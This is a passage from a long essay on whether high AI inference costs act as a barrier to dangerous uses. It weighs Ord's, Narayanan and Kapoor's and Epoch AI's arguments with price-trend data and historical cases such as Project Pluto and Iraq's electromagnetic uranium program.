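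How much warning this gives depends on how fast prices fall. If they fell tenfold each year, a rate Wiblin thought was a little too high, a system that costs $10,000 an hour today would cost $10 an hour in three years. Researchers with a large budget could therefore study what a system can do about three years before it became that cheap.

Developers could not see much further ahead than that by spending more. According to Ord, they can't get a million times as much useful reasoning just by running a model for longer. A model that writes a much longer chain of steps tends to become incoherent unless the developer has done a lot of work to train it to stay on track. AI might also change in more basic ways in the meantime, which would make today's most expensive system a poor guide to later ones.

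A more serious problem is that the public might not hear about the expensive system. Many current rules apply only to models that a company releases, and a company could keep its most expensive system for internal use. The interval is much less useful for preparing if only the developer knows it has begun. Ord is most worried about a company, or its home country's government, spending a million times the usual amount on inference for its own important work. He wants governments to ask companies what their internal models can do.

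### Stolen and downloaded models

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download and run on their own machines. When most of the cost is in training, the weights are valuable because someone who steals or downloads them gets the results of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and pays only for the computers to run the model.

If new ability comes from inference rather than training, someone who steals a model's weights still has to pay for most of the computing. If 99 percent of a model's computing happens when people use it, for example, stealing the weights saves only 1 percent. In the interview, Ord describes this as "bring your own compute." A criminal group running a stolen model on millions of tasks would need roughly as many chips as an honest company doing the same work.

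Ord concludes that stolen weights would become somewhat less valuable, and open-weight models somewhat less useful and less dangerous. He makes an exception for people who need a model for only a few tasks, such as finding information for a chemical or biological weapon.

While the same shift would strengthen the economic filter, it would weaken some existing controls on AI. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ basic computing operations. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is below that line, but with 10,000 times as much inference it might perform as well as one trained with 10²⁷. Inference is also easier than training to spread over many data centers, so governments would find it harder to track the most capable systems by watching the largest centers.

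### If the extra computing goes into training

This view assumes that new abilities will keep requiring extra inference each time someone uses the model. Developers may instead find a way to run the extra inference once, during training.

AlphaGo Zero, a system that Google DeepMind built to play Go, started with an untrained model. Given a position, the model estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search program called the model thousands of times to look ahead. Together they played much better than the model alone, but each move cost much more to compute.

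The system then played 25,000 games against itself using the search. Next, DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves that the search had chosen, a step called distillation. The improved model made the search better, so the search chose better moves for the next round of training. After 36 hours of this training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

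After 40 days it reached a rating of 5,185 with the search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best humans. The final model had started from nothing, but even without the search and its thousands of calls per move, it had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional.

If the same method works for language models, it turns a marginal cost into a fixed cost. The first human-level systems could then cost less than people, and stolen weights would be as valuable as ever. Ord thinks this could also speed up AI progress considerably and leave the public knowing less about what the leading models can do.

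Ord was not sure that the method would work. It is much harder to judge an essay or a business plan than a game of Go, which has clear rules and a definite winner. The improvements might stop after a few rounds, or each round might take too long. As of October 2025, he had not seen any company use the full method successfully on language models, though reports suggested that OpenAI had trained o3 partly on text written by o1. Companies have released much more capable models since then, but they say little about how much of the improvement came from larger models, better training or more inference. Ord expects companies to use more inference in training and afterward.

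His argument also assumes that pre-training has stalled or advances only slowly. If larger pre-trained models start to bring big improvements again, new abilities will add less to running costs.

Ord does not claim that the most capable systems would stay expensive forever, but he warns against assuming that prices can fall without limit. Prices will stop falling at some point, and nobody knows at what level. They might even stall at a level too high for almost all tasks until somebody makes a basic breakthrough.

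### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a new AI method to take decades to come into wide use across the economy, and their argument would still apply if running AI were free. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what an AI system can do and what it does dependably enough to be useful.

The essay compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. In both cases, better performance made it possible to gather better data, which improved performance further. AlphaZero needed only a few hours, because it could lose any number of practice games without doing harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could not put unsafe cars on public roads to find out what they got wrong.

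The problem is milder for an agent that books travel or answers customers' questions, but mistakes there are still serious enough to make learning on the job difficult. Much of what an agent would need to know is also missing from the internet. Employees know how their organization works without having written it down, and a hospital may be unwilling or not allowed to share its records with an AI company. Developers may therefore have to repeat the slow process of learning from experience in each industry and, for complicated tasks, in each organization.

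Tests can hide this gap. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam for American lawyers, but exams mostly measure knowledge. Testing whether a model can prepare a good legal filing is much harder, because there is no single right answer.

Radiology is another example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. According to Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. This may be because a job is more than a collection of separate tasks. The forecasts don't seem to rest on any identified ability at which radiologists beat AI.

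Liability adds to the delay. Malpractice liability, for example, raises L for the doctor or hospital. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) lists it, along with professional codes and medical device regulation, among the things that keep doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors were using AI, but this included tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

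Organizations also have to change before they get much out of a new technology. Electric generators were common in American industry for almost 40 years before they had much effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned the whole factory around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. A similar reorganization for AI would be part of the fixed cost F, and each organization would have to pay for its own.

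The *Guide* distinguishes having access to AI from using it. About 40 percent of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, but according to Narayanan's slides it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. OpenAI then greatly increased their use by having ChatGPT pick the model automatically. So the product's design caused at least some of the delay, and OpenAI could remove that part quickly.

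### Whether a more capable AI could remove the delay

Many people who expect faster change agree that these obstacles exist, but think a sufficiently capable AI would overcome them. For instance, it might do AI research and produce better systems, which would then solve the remaining problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system. A better-designed model still needs permission to treat patients, and a drug trial still takes just as long. They therefore expect AI's effects to come slowly even if it starts to improve itself. They write that disappointing models do not support their thesis and that a sudden breakthrough would not refute it.

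This reply is strong for a hospital, which needs the cooperation of patients, insurers and regulators. It seems weaker for work done entirely on computers, where AI could learn from its mistakes quickly and cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to the *Guide* that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

### Whether harm has to wait for adoption

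Narayanan and Kapoor claim in their 2025 essay that the risks of AI, like its benefits, come mainly from using it rather than developing it. This makes sense for accidents. An unreliable AI system can't black out a city until a power company connects it to the grid, and the company has good reasons to test it carefully first. Slow adoption also gives people time to learn how to supervise AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this supervision to become a large part of many jobs.

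This argument is much less convincing for deliberate misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Attackers can cause harm without slowly changing an organization first. A fraudster doesn't need a legal department's approval, and somebody else suffers the loss when the AI makes a mistake.

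For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on a separate argument about whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They note that software for finding security flaws has been better than humans in some respects for years, and that defenders have used these freely available tools to make their systems safer. They admit that similar changes in the past were painful at first, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI attacks. Slow adoption could increase that risk, since a hospital may take years to adopt new defenses while an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out.

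Besides information, a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The May 2026 essay proposes making these harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. It argues that restricting public access to capable models is less likely to work, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

### What the argument grants by late 2026

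In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it unlikely that only a few careful people have access to dangerous abilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their tone on self-improvement. In the *Guide*, they wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to it. In the November 2026 essay, they take the possibility seriously and plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. The agents could not do so in the first tests, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and tasks without them.

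They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to matter more than the speed of technical progress. Even if AI finds new drugs much faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years.

But they don't want to keep all of these obstacles. They ask whether drug trials could be faster, and they criticize people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. If reforms like these succeed, useful AI will spread more quickly, but some of the delay that protects against accidents will probably disappear. Their main protection is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

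Neither argument implies permanent protection. Ord says his analysis covers only the next couple of years. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor think in decades, and write only "We do not know" about what comes after the world they describe.

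## The view that the cost barrier is temporary

Ord expects the price of an expensive AI system to fall in steps as new groups of customers start buying it. People who call the cost barrier temporary agree, but they think prices fall so fast that hardly any ability stays too expensive for long. In their view, c in the deployment condition shrinks by a large factor every year while v stays about the same.

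Epoch AI made this argument in its 2026 reply to Ord, an essay on the inference cost burden. Its example is an AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, but at a cost of $50,000. If prices keep falling as fast as the most optimistic estimates suggest, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. ARC Prize (2025), the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, also thinks better engineering will bring costs down, though many and perhaps most of the problems AI could handle still cost more to solve than society will pay.

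The argument is about the price of a fixed level of ability, so it can hold even if each year's best model costs more to run than the previous year's.

### Measuring the fall

*The Price of Progress*, which Gundlach and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, probably gives the most careful estimate. They used the Internet Archive to collect Artificial Analysis's price lists from April 2024 to November 2025, and took the lowest price that any provider charged for each model. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on three tests, which Epoch AI had recorded, to get the cost of running each test on each model. This method accounts for models that are cheap per token but write very long answers.

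The tests were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a practice version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified (software repair problems). For each test, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time. The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ is the one that matters here, because it gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score.

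The main results exclude any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. The remaining models are the relevant ones for someone looking for the cheapest way to do a task.

| Test | Yearly price fall, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly price fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME practice test | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
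| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as prices falling by a factor of five to ten per year. The software result is much weaker than the other two, because it comes from only 13 data points and its confidence interval includes rising prices. This weakness matters because repairing software is closer to an AI agent's work than answering exam questions is.

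Prices also fell unevenly. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell about 31-fold per year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. An ability may therefore get cheaper very quickly when it is new and more slowly once it is already cheap.

### Why other estimates differ

In 2025 Epoch AI had found prices falling much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold per year depending on the test and the score. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by February 2025 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for $0.18. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

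These figures are prices per token, so they don't count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. They also include the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. In its 2026 essay, Epoch AI says the older figures are not ideal evidence and gives a very rough rate of decline of five to ten times per year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27 percent took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model's price per token was higher, so the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, or roughly fivefold per year.

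Some estimates show costs falling faster for programming. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* gives halving times between about 1.0 and 2.4 months on one coding test, depending on how one fits the trend line. Even the slowest rate is about a 30-fold drop per year.

At the other extreme, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, so they fall only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. These are token prices within each part of the market, and an economy model in 2026 is much better than one from 2023, so the price of a given level of ability has probably fallen faster.

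### Where the savings come from

Prices can fall because chips improve, because models need less computing for the same result, or because competition forces sellers to accept smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate these causes. Any hosting company can offer an open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the model costs to run. The prices of these models should reflect technical improvements more closely than the prices of models that only one company sells.

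The best-value open-weight models got about 4.6 times cheaper per year on both GPQA-Diamond and the AIME test. Chips account for a factor of about 1.4, and the paper attributes the remaining factor of a little over 3 to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. The rest of the overall fall in price is a rough measure of competition.

| Cause | GPQA-Diamond | AIME practice test |
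|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| More competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All together (multiplied, before rounding) | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The estimate for algorithms is close to what others have found for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, quotes an Epoch AI finding that the computing needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of a little under three each year.

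Developers can save computing by training a small model on a large model's output (distillation), so that the small model does the same work with fewer parameters. They can also train models to reason more briefly, and it seems they could shorten the reasoning a lot. ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle.

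The software around a model also affects its cost and performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games whose rules the player has to work out. With ARC Prize's standard software, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent for about $26,000. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 99.9 percent for about $19,000 with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

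AI has also started to help reduce the cost of running AI. Willison (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model in July 2026, to find calculations in the model's own operation that the company could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* suggests that such gains can compound, because better models help the technical team find further improvements.

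### Prices in 2026

The steepest price drop was on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at $4,500 per task, though Gundlach and colleagues give about $3,000. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent for $11.64 per task, about 390 times cheaper than the higher estimate. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93.0 percent for $1.88 per task.

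At face value, that is a fall of more than 2,000-fold in 14 months. But Vahdati and colleagues caution that the 390-fold fall mostly reflects newer systems working on fewer attempts in parallel. The o3 result came from a setting that used 172 times as much computing as a more economical one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). If cost was proportional to computing, the economical setting cost about $26 per task, though it scored lower. From $26 to $1.88 is a 14-fold fall, or nine- to tenfold per year. So the series fits the more modest estimates fairly well after adjusting for the first demonstration's wasteful use of computing.

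Commercial prices also fell in 2026. In July, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model of that generation, a score of 51 on its general index. Luna cost about 80 percent less per task than Sol. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, noted that the full-sized GPT-5.4 had the same score at a high reasoning setting. Three weeks after the test, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent.

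### How long the delay lasts

These rates make it possible to estimate how long cost will hold back a particular use. Let k be the excess cost, which is today's price divided by the most that a user would pay. If the price falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it has fallen by a factor of rᵗ. The task becomes affordable when rᵗ = k, so

t = log(k) / log(r)

For example, if a customer would pay at most $500 for Epoch AI's $50,000 website, the excess cost is a factor of 100. The wait is log(100)/log(10) = 2.0 years if the cost falls tenfold each year, and 2.9 years if it falls fivefold. The table gives the wait in years for other cases.

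| Annual price fall | 10 times too expensive | 100 times too expensive | 1,000 times too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 3-fold (roughly algorithms alone) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 1.9-fold (Du's economy models) | 3.7 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| 1.43-fold (chips alone) | 6.5 | 12.9 | 19.4 |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the excess cost, so even a very large excess adds little time. Making a task ten times more expensive adds only 1.0 to 1.4 years at the rates of decline that Gundlach and colleagues found. The delay depends much more on how fast the cost falls each year, and a modest change in that rate can add years.

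The wait also depends on how much a user is willing to pay. Someone willing to pay 100 times as much as an ordinary customer can start two to three years earlier. If that person wants to cause harm, the danger can begin before the price falls to what most businesses would pay.

### The newest abilities start out more expensive

The cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold per year while the price of reaching a fixed score fell, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Small improvements at the top can take much more computing. If computing gets ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

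Prices per token have gone up too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.1 and $14 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI charges $50 for GPT-6 Astra. It defended the increase from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 by saying that GPT-5.2 used fewer tokens on complex tasks.

The delay could therefore get longer with each generation. If the best model costs three times as much each year, users' budgets stay the same, and any given ability gets ten times cheaper per year, then each year's new abilities will take about half a year longer to become affordable than the previous year's (log(3)/log(10) ≈ 0.48). If the best model's cost instead rises 18-fold per year and the cost of a given ability falls fivefold, they will take 1.8 years longer. Every ability would still become cheap, but ordinary users would fall further behind the best models.

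This part of Ord's argument holds up best, but it assumes that budgets stay the same, and people will often pay more for a more capable system. The estimates of rising cost are also based on only five to seven record-setting models per test, so they could easily be wrong by a large factor.

### Why aircraft did not get cheap this way

The energy an aircraft needs to overcome drag is the drag multiplied by the distance it flies. Designers can reduce the drag and improve the engines, but they can't change the weight of the passengers or the distance from London to New York. This sets a minimum fuel cost, which was especially high for Concorde.

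Aircraft did become more efficient. The Boeing 747 carried each passenger about 1.4 times as far on a gallon of fuel as the 707, which had entered service about 12 years earlier. If AI prices fall fivefold each year, they fall by a factor of 1.4 in about two and a half months.

An AI customer, by contrast, is buying an answer, and many different calculations can produce the same answer. A smaller model may reach it with a hundredth of the computing. Every task must require some minimum amount of computing, but nobody knows what it is, and for narrow tasks it may be very low. The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million parameters, making it many thousands of times smaller than leading models, yet it scored 45 percent on the original ARC-AGI puzzles.

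General-purpose agents may need much larger models. Epoch AI thinks a model below some number of parameters is probably too small to be a strong general agent, however well its developer distills it. If running a model of the minimum size costs more than a use is worth, the formula for the delay no longer applies, and the use stays unaffordable until somebody finds a different method.

### Energy and chip shortages

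Electricity is AI's closest equivalent to jet fuel, but it makes up a much smaller share of the cost. Suppose a chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt, and the chip rents for $2 an hour. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up 5 percent of the rent. If the price of electricity doubled, the rent would rise by about 5 percent. A fivefold annual fall in costs would cancel that increase in less than two weeks.

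A shortage of power plants or grid connections could have a larger effect, because it would limit how many chips companies can run, much as a shortage of chips would. If either shortage doubled the price of computing once, every use would become affordable three to five months later than otherwise. If the price doubled every year, a fivefold annual fall in cost would become a 2.5-fold one, and a task that is now 100 times too expensive would take 5.0 years to become affordable instead of 2.9.

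Chips could also stop improving. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost would then fall 3.7-fold a year instead of 5.3-fold, and the wait for the same task would grow from 2.8 years to 3.5. So hardware trouble could slow the fall in cost noticeably, but would stop it only if the trouble were severe and kept getting worse.

### Prices below cost

AI companies spend a lot of investors' money, and some may be selling below cost. If so, their prices may rise when the money runs out.

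The length of the delay, however, depends on how fast prices fall, and such losses do not affect that rate if the discount is constant, because every price is then too low by the same factor. For discounts alone to explain a 5.3-fold annual fall over the 19 months of the study, the ratio of cost to price would have had to grow about 14-fold. A company that broke even at the start would have been charging about 7 percent of its costs at the end.

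The open-weight models are better evidence, since a company that only hosts other people's models has less reason to lose money on each customer, although some hosts may also have investors willing to cover losses. Prices for these models fell almost as fast as the overall trend on GPQA-Diamond, but less than half as fast on the AIME test. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine doesn't depend on anyone's discount. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models that run on consumer hardware match the performance of the best models within about a year.

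OpenAI's 80 percent cut to Luna's price is harder to interpret, because the model was only weeks old. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the cut to improvements in every major part of the company's technology. That may well be true, but outsiders can't tell how much of the cut came from OpenAI accepting a lower profit margin.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* that competition can only push prices down until they reach cost. In that earlier analysis, the price trend for all models had already begun to slow toward the trend for open-weight ones. It is therefore safer to assume that prices will fall by a factor of four to five per year, rather than ten, for the next few years.

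### Benchmark gains that do not carry over

The most serious objection is that a cheap model may match an expensive one on benchmarks but not in practical use. Developers know which benchmarks customers look at, and they may train on similar questions. Epoch AI says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the real one.

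When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colors in the instructions. The model's reasoning still referred to the color that ARC uses for each number, which strongly suggests that it had seen a lot of ARC material in training. ARC Prize could not tell whether this exposure was deliberate or how much it helped.

ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the objection. It uses unfamiliar games partly to make this kind of preparation harder. The best system in the 2025 preview scored about 13 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in 2026. That would be hard to explain if AI companies were only getting better at old tests. But the objection is mainly about cheap models, and Astra is one of the most expensive.

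The relevant measure of a dangerous capability is performance on the harmful task itself. A model that can answer science questions for a few cents may still fail partway through breaking into a company's network. The price of completing such a task could be falling more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score, and the limited data on software repair don't rule this out.

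## The view that the cost barrier is illusory

In 1973 an airline could compare Concorde with the Boeing 747 and choose the aircraft that made more money. People who call the cost barrier illusory accept that markets reject unprofitable products, but they doubt that the gravest dangers ever come from products that have to make money. Neither a government preparing for war nor someone who wants to start an epidemic needs to sell weapons at a profit.

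The deployment condition still applies to such people, but the values and losses in it are their own, and someone else may already have paid the fixed cost F. A use can therefore be worthwhile for an attacker even if it wouldn't be for any business.

Four arguments support this view. States pay for things that no customer would buy. A method that industry has dropped as uneconomic remains usable. Some harms require using a technology only a few times. Dangerous abilities come with general AI models that companies sell for other work. The view is hardest to defend for an AI system that acts on its own and has to earn the money for its computing, because such a system can't easily avoid the market.

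### States that pay for what no market would

While the United States was working on a nuclear-powered bomber, it was also developing a nuclear-powered missile, Project Pluto, whose engine worked. The engine was a ramjet, which needs no compressor because the missile's speed forces air into the engine and through to the reactor. The missile had no crew, so it needed only a few thousand pounds of shielding, compared with more than 100,000 for the bomber. It would also fly just once, so the engine had to last only about a day.

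The first test engine ran for a few seconds in May 1961, according to a history by the Nevada National Security Site (2023), where the tests took place. Three years later, a version light enough to fly ran at full power for five minutes and produced the equivalent of more than 35,000 pounds of thrust. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force canceled the project, which had cost $260 million, less than two months later, on July 1, 1964.

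Cost does not seem to have been the reason Pluto was cancelled. According to the history, it was cancelled because it would have deafened and irradiated people along its route, some of them in allied countries, and because the Air Force already had ballistic missiles that could do the same job. Supporters thought Pluto would be cheap. In *PLUTO... A New Strategic System or Just Another Test Program?*, an article in an Air Force magazine shortly before the cancellation, Butz (1964) guessed that each missile would cost $5 million or less, considerably less than a B-52 bomber. In that estimate, a hundred missiles would cost under $1 billion and carry as much destructive power as 60 Polaris submarines. Butz was an enthusiast writing about a missile that nobody had flown, and flight tests alone would have cost $200 million to $500 million. But even the critics in Congress mostly objected to something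 other than cost. The House Appropriations Committee accepted that the engine worked but pointed out that the military had no requirement for it, and left $1 million in the budget to put the project into storage.

Russia has since gone further with a similar idea. On October 21, 2025, it flew a missile called Burevestnik over the Arctic for hours, and both Russian and Western sources say a small reactor powered it. Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the general staff, reported that the missile covered 14,000 kilometers in about 15 hours.

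Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026) describes how Jake Hecla and R. Scott Kemp, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out the missile's size from Russian videos by comparing it with objects like a desk and a fire extinguisher. They concluded that the missile must fly at about 575 miles per hour to stay in the air, close to the 580 that Gerasimov's figures imply. They think the engine is most likely a turbojet that sends air straight through the reactor, as General Electric's design for the American bomber did. If so, the missile's flight was the first by any aircraft, with or without a crew, on nuclear power. Hecla described the missile as "possible, but wildly expensive and very dangerous."

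Some doubt remains about the flight. Russia released no footage of it. An engine of this type should also leave radioactive gas behind. In The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026), Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst who follows the tests, says he knows of no monitoring station that has detected any after flights from the Arctic test site. The wind may just have been blowing the wrong way. The article reported in August that aircraft and ships for tracking missiles had gathered near the site again.

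The Russian government has continued the missile program despite failures that would probably have bankrupted a company. By 2019 it had tested the missile at least 13 times, with only two partial successes. That August, an explosion that experts commonly link to the missile killed five employees of the state nuclear company, and two more people died later. After the 2025 flight, President Putin ordered preparations for deployment.

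One could object that states also consider whether a weapon is worth its cost. The United States had a working engine and more than enough money, but still decided that Pluto was not worth having. Russia may have made a bad decision. Hecla says that armed forces routinely shoot down cruise missiles and that Russia's would be no harder to stop. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies missiles at Middlebury College, called it "kind of useless." Hecla suspects that somebody in the nuclear industry talked Putin into it, or that the reactor is a step toward something more useful, such as a surveillance drone. If the only weapons that states build despite the cost are of little use, there is less to worry about.

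This objection is right that states choose, but cost had little to do with the choice. The United States gave up a missile that its supporters expected to be cheap, and Russia kept one that Hecla considers wildly expensive. Each government's belief about whether it needed the weapon mattered more. A government that believed it needed an AI system would probably pay to run it at a price no business would consider. This danger is limited because few governments could afford such a system, and other countries know who they are and can threaten or negotiate with them.

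### Iraq and the obsolete method

During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium for its first atomic bombs partly with electromagnetic separation, a method that uses very large magnets. A nearby plant using a different process could make more enriched uranium for less money. According to the National Park Service, many of the electromagnetic machines were shut down as a result by the end of 1946, and more than 20,000 people lost their jobs. This is a better example of the economic filter than the nuclear aircraft, because electromagnetic separation had done its job before a cheaper process displaced it.

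In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been using the same method. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that American analysts had discounted the possibility because the method had been slow and inefficient in the 1940s. Most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges, which are more modern, and Iraq was working on those too.

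The inspectors found the electromagnetic program partly because it was so wasteful. Leslie Thorne, who worked on the inspections for the International Atomic Energy Agency, recounts the discovery in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). In May 1991 the first team visited a site where Iraq said it made transformers, and noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for that. Soon afterward, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near another site. A second team tracked the discs to a military camp, where guards refused to let the inspectors in. Two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a back exit. Others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, including the discs, which were magnets. Iraq admitted to the program on July 7.

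Thorne thought it was a mistake to call the method obsolete, because engineers could greatly improve it using what they had learned from computers and large particle accelerators since 1945, "providing economy is not a prime objective." Iraq evidently did not put economy first. The equipment and staff of its whole nuclear weapons program may have been worth $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991, according to *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program*, a 1992 article by Jay Davis and David Kay. Davis and Kay judged that the electromagnetic plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

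Iraq spent billions of dollars on its nuclear program but never got a bomb. Britain's Iraq Inquiry cites a finding that there was no sign Iraq had ever produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material.

In 1985 the program's leading scientists promised Saddam Hussein a major breakthrough by 1990. *Unclear Physics*, a history of the Iraqi and Libyan programs by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2016), describes a meeting in April 1987 at which the head of the program admitted to his colleagues that they would miss the deadline. They had put enormous resources into electromagnetic separation, but the trials still did not give reliable results. The other methods had made little progress because the electromagnetic work had taken so much of the money. The scientists were too frightened to tell Saddam about the delay.

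This is good evidence that an inefficient method can slow a program down, even when the people in charge don't care about the cost. A country has only so many engineers, and those working on a poor method can't work on a better one. Money may not help much if the program is run badly enough. Libya spent enormous sums over three decades without getting close to a bomb. Its scientists often didn't come to work, and some equipment stayed in its boxes because staff feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it.

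The inefficient method delayed Iraq by several years, but the delay would probably not have lasted. The Iraqi program began to make some progress in the late 1980s, after a reorganization and purchases of equipment abroad. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) concludes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990, which led to the war that ended the program. Nobody can test this claim, but she is hardly inclined to exaggerate how competent the program was.

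Iraq also benefited from the assumption that nobody would use such a method. The electricity supply that revealed the site in 1991 had been there before the war, but analysts were mostly looking for centrifuges. Anyone who relies on cost to prevent a dangerous use of AI could make a similar mistake. Running a model on an enormous scale takes a great many chips. The owner of a data center can notice this, but only if they think the use is plausible enough to look for.

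An abandoned way of running AI would be much easier to revive than Iraq's magnets were, because nobody has to build a factory. OpenAI's record run on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024 wasted computing and was a foolish way to run a business, but anyone with an open-weight model and enough rented chips can repeat the method by having the model attempt the same problem hundreds of times.

### When a few uses are enough

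Ord's argument that high running costs will limit AI applies mostly to large-scale use, because the total bill is the cost per task multiplied by the number of tasks. The argument is much weaker for someone who needs a model for only a handful of tasks than for someone who wants to replace a million workers or cheat a million people.

| Inference cost per task | 10 tasks | 10,000 tasks | 10 million tasks |
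|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| $100 | $1,000 | $1 million | $1 billion |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $100 million | $100 billion |

At $10,000 per task, nobody is going to run a fraud against ten million people. But a wealthy individual, a small terrorist group or almost any government could afford $100,000 for ten tasks.

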